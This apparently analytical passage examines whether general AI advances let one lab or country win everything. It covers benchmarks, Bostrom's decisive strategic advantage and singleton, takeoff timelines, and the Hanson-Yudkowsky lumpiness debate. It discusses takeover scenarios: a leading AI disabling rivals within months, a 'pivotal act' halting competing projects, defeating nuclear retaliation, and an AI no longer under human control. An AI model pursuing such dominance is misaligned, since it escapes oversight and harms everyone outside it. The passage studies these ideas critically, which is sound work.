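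Kelly and colleagues also emphasise how models score when they must be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of a question. The questions were arranged in families of four variants, and the top five models averaged only 85.8 percent on this measure. Most of the drop follows from the single-try score, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 88.5 percent of the time. A job with many steps therefore needs an error rate far below the 3 percent implied by a benchmark score of 97 percent.

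Models' errors are uneven even within vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides seeing into 21 abilities, including counting, reading text and recognising colours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them, Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max in five and another model, Seed-Evolving, in two. Before GPT-6 Astra's results were added, all eight models had failed the same 16 percent of questions in all three attempts. Models also tend to fail for the same reasons. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed answers to questions about pictures by the cause of the failure. Misreading something visible caused 53 percent of the failures, misjudging something unstated, such as a person's intention, 41 percent, and faulty abstract reasoning 5 percent. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80 percent of the failures had the same cause, and comparing models with one another cannot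 reveal such shared weaknesses.

Models do perform well on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests how well people and models can work out how objects in a scene would be arranged after something has moved. GPT-6 Astra answered 94 percent of the questions about relative position correctly, compared with 87 percent for people. On questions that depend on distance, such as how many objects are near another one, it scored 86 percent and people scored 71 percent. These margins are rough because people and models answered different selections of questions.

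AI models may also be weak at learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in July that uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience, and reported that they struggle to do so.

Abilities can also improve at similar speeds while staying far apart. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. Ho and colleagues' general scale predicted these horizons well (R² = 0.85), and better than most single benchmarks did (median R² = 0.62). But METR's original tasks were mostly about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made similar estimates for other fields and found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software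 and reasoning, but growing at a comparable rate. Those levels are now out of date, but the finding still shows that a general score can rise while abilities remain very uneven.

### General models against specialists

If one ability governed everything, a strong enough general model would eventually beat specialised systems in their own fields. This has happened in mathematics. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, working with a separate geometry program, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into the proof-checking language Lean, and the programs took up to three days on one problem. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems. They worked in ordinary English and within the contestants' time limit of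 two four-and-a-half-hour sessions.

The problems differed between the two years, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the general models won under harder conditions. They have since gone far beyond contest problems. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the mathematician Levent Alpöge guiding its approach.

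These successes are weaker evidence for a single underlying ability than they appear, because the general models adopted much of what had made the specialist system strong, including practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. Google had given its 2025 model extra training in mathematical proof and a collection of good solutions to learn from. Claude wrote its proof in Lean, the language AlphaProof was designed around.

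In weather forecasting, by contrast, the leading AI systems are still separate from language models, even where they use the same Transformer design. A chatbot asked about tomorrow's weather normally looks up a forecast made by another system. A language model's knowledge is of little use for the task, because the input and output are both grids of temperatures, pressures and winds covering the whole planet. A language model can write the code for a forecasting network or run one as a tool, but the specialist network still makes the forecast.

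Robotics lies somewhere in between. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That month, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model built to control robots, and reported that a humanoid using its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success.

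The gap between 61 and 96 percent does not measure the advantage of specialising, because the two systems took different tests. The language models controlled a simulated robot in ten different tasks, while the factory robot was real and repeated one kind of job in a place chosen to demonstrate it. The two kinds of system also overlap, since some robot models, such as RT-2, started out as general ones. Still, the fact that a language model can control a humanoid body at all, even in a simulation, is good evidence that some general ability carries over to movement. Measuring how much extra training in robotics adds would require testing both systems on the same robot and the same tasks.

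## Why do general advances suggest that one winner takes all?

A language model that can prove theorems, write software and steer a simulated robot gives its owner an advantage in many fields at once. Some people conclude that the first laboratory or country to build a much better model will take the lead in every field and keep it. That would make AI a winner-takes-all contest, in which the first to succeed gains nearly everything.

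Generality alone doesn't get that far. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. An advance improves nearly every ability that matters.
2. It arrives as a large jump, so its owner is suddenly far ahead.
3. Rivals cannot copy it soon.
4. The owner can convert the extra ability into economic or military power.
5. The lead then sustains itself, because the owner uses it to move faster or to hold the others back.

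The conclusion depends on all five steps, so it is less likely than any single step. If each step has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

### Where the argument can fail

A very large advance can still be too local to let one winner take all. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 protein-folding contest by a wide margin, but it gave DeepMind no advantage in finance or missile design, and DeepMind's competitors kept all their other strengths.

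Computer chips are about as general as a technology can be, but they improved gradually. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years. A manufacturer one year behind the leader was therefore behind by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, so it lost sales but could still compete. Chipmaking did end up concentrated in a few companies, but that took decades and had a lot to do with the high cost of factories.

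The Transformer was general too, but neither Google, which invented it, nor OpenAI, the first company to profit from it, kept the field to itself. Google published the design, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, OpenAI looked far ahead of Google. A year and a half later, according to *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, Google was "putting up a very serious fight".

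Superior ability may also fail to bring control. American forces in Afghanistan were far ahead of the Taliban in almost every technology, and the Taliban had no hope of copying it, yet they returned to power after twenty years of war. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, adds the examples of Vietnam, Iraq and North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have Stone Age tools and still keep the modern world out. Nobody has tried very hard to get in, however, because the island has little that outsiders want. Aschenbrenner gives the opposite example of the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. These cases are compatible because a technological lead helps much more with destroying an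 army than with making a population accept a new government.

Finally, a real lead may not last. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for 49 months, from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop Soviet physicists from building their own with help from spies.

The steps are not completely independent, because strong feedback at the end can make up for the lack of a jump at the beginning. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), in answer to the common objection that if AI improves gradually, many projects will advance together and none will get far ahead. He relied on historical analogies, described his case as at best one argument among many, and later found a key part of it flawed.

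### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the conclusion its best-known form. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he says that a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead, in technology and other things, is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The project could then form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Its powers would include the ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy, according to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

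In Bostrom's analysis, whether anyone gets such an advantage depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts many years, several projects will go through it at the same time, and probably none will be far enough ahead to dominate.

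Bostrom considers an intermediate case, in which a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. A project takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence.

| Month | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts its takeoff | – |
| 6 | Two-thirds of the way to the crossover | Starts its takeoff |
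| 9 | Reaches the crossover | A third of the way to the crossover |
| 12 | Reaches strong superintelligence | Two-thirds of the way to the crossover |
| 15 | – | Would reach the crossover |

The two takeoffs overlap for half a year, but the leader is still superintelligent for three months before its rival reaches the crossover to the explosive stage. Bostrom thinks the leader could use that time to disable the competition permanently. Moderate copying wouldn't let the rival catch up. If stolen results cut its first stage from nine months to six, it would reach the crossover only as the leader finished. The example depends much more on whether the last stage is really so short and whether three months are enough to disarm everyone else.

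To estimate how large leads usually are, Bostrom compared six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The gaps ranged from one month, for putting a person in space, to 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Gaps of this size are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so whether the leader gains a decisive advantage depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that before large language models existed, Bostrom's contemporaries imagined programs that could rewrite themselves without lengthy training. Extrapolating from language models instead suggests a takeoff of months to years, which makes a decisive advantage less likely.

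Bostrom recognises that copying can help laboratories close behind the leader. He compares it to a headwind, which slows the leading cyclist and spares those riding close behind. But a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter. Similarly, a laboratory that is too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, because they depend on technology it doesn't have. A large jump would therefore make copying harder, so the whole argument is somewhat stronger than its five steps would suggest if taken separately.

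A small group would need to improve a great deal before it could dominate the world economically. In the online discussion of Bostrom's chapter in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Another participant objected that the team could concentrate on one crucial area, such as weapons, or steal what it needed. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of such a successful firm. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise.

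The leader would also have to overcome the threat of retaliation from any country with nuclear weapons. Pimpale lists three ways to do that: eliminate the leaders who would order the counterattack, destroy the weapons before anyone can launch them, or make the damage bearable with shelters and missile defences. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome the threat. Better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles, and robot factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to get past them. This looks like one of the weaker parts of Aschenbrenner's case, because his examples have little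 engineering behind them and a first strike has to work almost perfectly on the first attempt.

An actor with a decisive advantage may not use it. Bostrom suggests that the United States may have had such an advantage, or been able to get one, during its nuclear monopoly. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, advocated threatening or launching a first strike. President Eisenhower rejected the idea of a preventive war because it would kill so many people. Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner might plausibly be willing to use it. That condition is sensible for predicting what a democracy will do, but it is less reassuring about a dictator or an AI system that humans no longer control.

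### Why people skip the middle steps

Few people would expect a better missile to decide the future of the world. They would ask how long rivals would take to copy it and how much it would matter in a war. These questions seem unnecessary for a general advance in AI, because if one advance solves every kind of problem, only whoever makes it first seems to matter.

Part of this intuition is sound. Aschenbrenner points out that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and still maintain the military balance by being stronger elsewhere. If an advance improved everything, a country that lacked it would have no stronger area to compensate.

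A general ability also seems to supply the missing steps by itself. An AI that is better at everything is better at computer security, engineering and AI research, so it can protect its owner's secrets, design weapons and extend its own lead. Bostrom adds that an AI project run by AI would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

But an AI system can improve at a task without improving enough to win. It might double the speed of weapons research and still need five years to build the factories. It might greatly improve security and still lose its secrets to a rival whose own AI is nearly as good at breaking in. Real models are also better at some tasks than others, as their trouble with pictures shows. The comparison to a key omits these limits and the fact that people can copy keys.

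### What generality does for rivals

Generality also makes an advance more attractive to copy. Suppose that copying it costs a rival $50 million, and that it is worth $10 million in each field where it works. If it works in one field, the rival would lose $40 million by copying it. If it works in a hundred, the rival gains a billion dollars for the same $50 million. In general, copying pays when

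*n* × *v* > *c*,

where *n* is the number of fields, *v* is the value in each and *c* is the cost of copying. The cost may rise with generality too, but there is no reason for it to rise as fast, since a single idea can serve every field.

More people can also build on a general idea, as biologists, weather forecasters and robot builders did with the Transformer. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes other ways ideas spread. Staff and interns move between companies. Talented researchers like to work where they can publish, because it builds their reputation. Companies do research partly to understand and use what others discover.

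If everyone has the same algorithms, Bostrom continues, the main remaining differences are in data and computing power, which are harder for a small group to monopolise than a secret idea. But he also thinks openness could help a small group win. If all projects share what they know and only one insight is missing, a few people might find it, whereas if each group had to discover everything for itself, the largest would have the advantage. This matters only if that insight is enough to set off an intelligence explosion on existing hardware.

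The inventor also has more to gain from secrecy. Two of the main ideas in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a key, became public in 1976 and 1978. British intelligence had known them since the early 1970s. Nobody leaked them, but academics found them independently within a few years.

The strength of the counterargument therefore depends on how long the contest lasts. Generality gives rivals a stronger motive to catch up but no extra time to do it. A rival that needs eighteen months to copy an advance will be very well rewarded if the contest lasts a decade, but will get nothing if someone wins in six months.

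### Who has expected one winner

The people who made this expectation famous seldom argued for all five steps. The statistician I. J. Good argued for the feedback step. He wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good was writing about humanity and its machines, and did not predict there that one company or country would defeat the rest. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised Good's idea in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, later argued that a takeoff might last only days or hours, and coined the term "pivotal act" for using one AI to halt all competing projects.

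DeepMind's founders emphasised generality. Demis Hassabis told Fortune he started the company in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". In an earlier talk reported by IBTimes UK, he compared DeepMind to the Apollo space programme and said it would reach its goal through general-purpose learning machines. Hassabis was describing what he hoped the technology could do, and he did not say that its owner should rule anyone.

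Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, worried about a single winner. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes a 2016 email in which he wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk initially said, in 2015, that the best defence was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have it alone. Greg Brockman, another founder, likewise hoped to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", according to *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*.

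By 2017 the founders had the same fear about one another. According to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute (2024), Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a planned for-profit company. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They reminded him that OpenAI's aim was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating one, according to the text in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The emails became public through a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, and OpenAI published its timeline to defend itself, so the selection may be one-sided. But the founders evidently assumed that whoever controlled the first AGI would be extremely powerful.

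In September 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". News reports usually left out that he also said nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. Those remarks fit poorly with his prediction, and he didn't explain how leading in AI would make anyone ruler of the world.

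Aschenbrenner came closest to defending the whole argument. He expects billions of automated researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he writes, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", because the leader's AI might be far beyond human ability when its rival's had only reached it. His main evidence is the Gulf War, where the lead was at least 20 years, so the comparison works only if AI speeds up research as much as he expects. He also warns that China could steal the most important algorithms, or a finished model, from American laboratories. He considers their security very poor, so his prediction of American dominance depends on improving it greatly.

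According to Mateusz, before 2024 an "AI race" could mean either a race for domination or ordinary economic competition. Aschenbrenner's essay and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, did the most to spread the first meaning. Mateusz also distinguishes the belief that some AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the belief that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the attempt. People often hold both beliefs, but the first can be true even if the second is false.

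*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the expectation that one winner takes all. One of its examples comes from Anthropic, which told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The claim is rarely made with dates, though a company raising money had good reason to make it. President Donald Trump made a similar claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in September 2026.

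Such statements show that some people at the top of companies and governments hold this belief, but not how common it is. Surveys of researchers tend to ask related questions instead. In a 2023 survey with 2,778 participants, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Someone can expect that and still think that many countries will share the gains.

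### Who expects many winners

The main opponents dispute different steps. The economist Robin Hanson rejects the jump. On his blog *Overcoming Bias* he agrees that change will be rapid once AI can replace most human workers, but expects it to be "spread across the world, not concentrated in one main localized AI system". He thinks one team could get far ahead only if AI progress came in unusually few and large pieces. Research on innovation generally finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and Hanson thinks AI has followed this pattern so far. He allows for exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, so the disagreement is about whether AI will be another one. If he is right, designing one AI whose values stay fixed won't be enough for safety, because it won't control the many others at a similar level. Governing them all would require strong global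 institutions.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than a single all-purpose machine. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating, designing a chip or checking a proof. AI research is itself a set of such tasks, which people can automate one by one, so the technology as a whole improves faster without any single system rewriting itself. A powerful rogue agent that appeared later would face very capable defensive systems already in place. This is a good reply to the fear that one AI takes over, but a weaker reply to the fear that one company does, because a single company could own most of the services.

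Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on how ability turns into power. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them, and argue that this last step can go only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the methods improve quickly. Their argument is strong for hospitals and courts, where a laboratory needs other people's cooperation, but weaker for computer hacking or AI research inside the laboratory, where the owner can use a new model the same day.

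Dan Wang, who writes about China's technology, doubts that rivals will be far enough behind for one winner to take all. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he says that Chinese laboratories trail American ones, but not by years, and would probably follow closely if an American company built a superintelligence. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes the letter, thinks that being first with the bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War, but that it's less clear whether coming second made much difference in the Cold War.

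The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power through diffusion, their spread into everyday use across the economy, so the countries that gain most are not necessarily the inventors. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. In Ding's account, this was because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and spread machine-made interchangeable parts through many industries. Japan's success in electronics in the 1980s did not let it overtake the United States, partly because American firms adopted computers more widely. On this view, generality favours whoever has the most people able to use an advance. Ding's cases took decades, though, and a country can win by diffusion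 only if the contest lasts long enough for the technology to spread.

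## Does AI progress come in large jumps or small steps?

A general advance gives its owner a sudden lead only if it is also large. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about how likely that is in AI. They disagree mainly about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones.

### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts the two men wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky predicted that one AI would at some point improve itself until it was far more capable than anything else in the world, perhaps within weeks or hours. They called this local kind of intelligence explosion "foom". Hanson expected many teams to share the progress.

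Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve one another, keeps the results to itself, and then suddenly expands to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. A few years later the team had lost most of its funding and broken up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough to build most tools, which also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

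A simple example shows why he thinks lumpy progress makes it more likely that one team will pull far ahead. Suppose two teams each have an even chance of making any particular advance within a year. If progress consists of 100 small advances, each team will make about 50 of them, and the leader will usually be fewer than ten ahead. If progress consists of one big advance, there is an even chance that only one team will have it. In both cases, leaks and shared standards shrink the gap by letting rivals copy the best design.

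Yudkowsky thought the history of innovation was a poor guide to AI progress. People have improved their tools for thousands of years, but the tools have barely changed the design of the human brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have that limit. On this view, Engelbart failed because the feedback from his tools to their makers was too weak.

*Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson's account of a live debate in 2011, reduces the disagreement to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky's best evidence that such insights exist was that humans completely outdid chimpanzees, their close relatives. Hanson answered that humans had gained the ability to accumulate culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough of it. He also said most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people use old methods more vigorously.

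### AlphaGo Zero as evidence

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go from the rules alone, looked like the kind of jump that Hanson doubted. He gave three reasons in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. First, the program played better without centuries of human knowledge of Go, although Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than design. Second, one laboratory built it without components from a market of suppliers. Third, in about two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, though none redesigned itself. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

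Hanson replied that one large event should barely change anyone's estimate of how common large events are. A single big earthquake, for instance, is weak evidence about the distribution of earthquake sizes.

An example with invented numbers shows how much seeing one large jump should matter. Suppose there have been 100 important advances in AI, and that large jumps make up 1 percent of advances if Hanson is right and 5 percent if Yudkowsky is right. The chance of seeing at least one jump is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent on Hanson's view and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99 percent on Yudkowsky's. Seeing at least one should therefore raise an undecided person's confidence in Yudkowsky's view from 50 percent to only 61 percent. Two jumps would be better evidence, as Hanson acknowledged. The chance of seeing at least two is 26 percent on Hanson's view and 96 percent on Yudkowsky's, which would bring the undecided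 person to 78 percent.

AlphaFold 2's wide margin in the 2020 protein contest may be the second jump. But people remember striking cases much better than dull ones, so a fair count must include all the fields that had no jumps.

Hanson also said that AlphaGo Zero was only one more simple general tool. Programmers already had others that were superhuman at their own tasks, such as methods for sorting lists. In his experience, software that does many different things needs complicated combinations of such tools, and an AI able to do most of the work in an economy would need more of them than any other program.

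This second reply has held up less well than the first. Language models now do a very wide range of tasks with one fairly simple design, and Yudkowsky has said that even he was surprised by how little complexity was necessary. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about 15 years after the debate began, also faults Hanson for thinking Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, was a promising route to AI. But it finds that Hanson's predictions were slightly better overall. He predicted that AI designs would converge and that teams would easily build on one another's work, while Yudkowsky expected designs to stay too different for that. Yudkowsky also greatly underestimated the importance of compute, and guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer might be able to run a mind as capable as a human's.

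### Citations as a test of lumpiness

In 2018 Hanson suggested using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, meaning concentrated in a few large advances. Bigger advances attract more citations, so if machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, its citations should be more unequally distributed. In most disciplines, the distribution has nearly the same shape once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year, and Hanson expected machine learning to fit the same pattern.

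Hanson acknowledged that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the second best or a hundred times better, and every field would look equally lumpy. He thought this unlikely and asked for evidence.

Other studies make Hanson's test harder to interpret. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011), published before he proposed it, found that many fields share one citation distribution but quite a few do not. An unusual result for machine learning would therefore be less remarkable than Hanson assumed. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (Golosovsky, 2020) distinguishes a paper's inherent appeal, which follows a very similar distribution in different disciplines,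 from how news of it spreads, which varies by discipline. A field could thus have unequal citations because its researchers all hear about the same papers.

The closest data come from a study of scientists who use AI, by Hao, Xu and colleagues. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), reports that the top fifth of AI papers received about 80 percent of the citations, and that citations were more unequal among AI papers than among other papers in every field it examined. This is only weak evidence against Hanson's expectation, because most of these papers apply AI to other sciences, and a fashion for AI could produce the same inequality.

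### How common jumps are

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By this measure, computer chess jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare in technology generally. The group had confirmed about five such jumps when it wrote the paper, though its search was unfinished.

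The count leaves out measures that start from zero, such as the number of aeroplanes in the world on the day of the first flight. Yudkowsky's favourite examples are of this kind. AI Impacts replies that an important new technology should also cause a jump in something people were already measuring, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The group found no convincing reason to expect AI progress to jump more often than progress in other technologies. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, adds that somebody could take over the world without any jump, but this seems less likely.

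*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a late 2021 exchange in which Paul Christiano argued with Yudkowsky that progress will be gradual. Christiano predicts that the world economy, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double within four years before it doubles within one. His main reason is that anyone who can build an impressive machine could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and the worse one would already have been useful. He still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

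Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than a somewhat larger version of one that nearly worked. He also returned to the example of chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. By contrast, he argued, AI companies are looking for anything that makes their products more useful, so they are unlikely to overlook a large, easy gain for years. This is a good answer for abilities that companies know how to measure and sell, but a weaker one for abilities that nobody has thought of testing.

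### Where the gains in efficiency came from

These arguments rest largely on analogies, and each man could find more of them to support his side. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the size of individual advances in one part of AI, the pretraining of language models.

Gundlach and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method would need to reach the same loss as the newer one. In 2024, Anson Ho and other researchers had estimated from the results of hundreds of language models that the gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which advances it came from.

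Researchers started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each attention step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter | SGD, which uses one step size for all | 1.67 |
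| Rotary position markers | The position markers of 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary, while a Transformer uses attention to access every earlier token directly. With all the tested changes combined, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

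Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a combined gain of 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare the test to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed.

Published estimates for advances they did not test add factors of about 2 for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76, which is still about 290 times too small to explain the figure of 22,000.

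### Two advances that grow with compute

The missing gains may appear only in larger models. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, starting at 1.6 million parameters. They fitted a curve of the form

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^−*α*,

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text. The constant *A* sets the height of the curve, and *α* determines how fast the loss falls. They found *α* = 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times more compute, the part of the loss above 1.9 therefore falls by 19 percent for a Transformer and by 14 percent for an LSTM.

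Because of this small difference, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times more compute to keep up with a Transformer that gets ten times more. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. It was a factor of 7.9 at the loss used in the first experiments, 29 at a lower loss, and an estimated 77 from the fitted curves for the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017. The smaller changes made to the Transformer since 2017 had almost no effect on *α*, so their benefit stays about the same at every scale.

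The second advance that depends on scale was a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With 100 times more compute, a developer following their formula would make the model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, found that model size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 10 times each for the same increase in compute. The rule is called Chinchilla, after their model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from the published formulas, without new training runs.

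For the compute of a leading model in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 since the LSTM. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the rebalancing a factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributes about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be worked out with logarithms:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3360 = (5.86 + 1.31) / 8.12 = 0.88.

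Two advances therefore account for 88 percent of the gain that the team reconstructed. Their share falls to about 72 percent if the original estimate of 22,000 is right, because the reconstructed gain of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller.

The experiments support the general pattern better than the exact numbers. None of the models had more than 29 million parameters, and the large-scale figures are extrapolations to many thousands of times more compute. If the difference between the two values of *α* were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured results at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that the figure of 22,000 may be about ten times too high.

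The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very few have done the same for LSTMs. Better LSTM training settings might narrow the gap. The study also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, reasoning models or anything after 2023. It did not test better data, which could be a large part of what is missing.

### A large advance without a sudden lead

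These results partly support each side of the old debate. Yudkowsky was right that a few advances can matter far more than the rest, at least in pretraining. Hanson's view that value is spread over many small improvements fits poorly, because the other changes together added little. But the gains from the two big advances did not arrive all at once, and this matters because Hanson's main concern was whether one team would suddenly pull away from the others.

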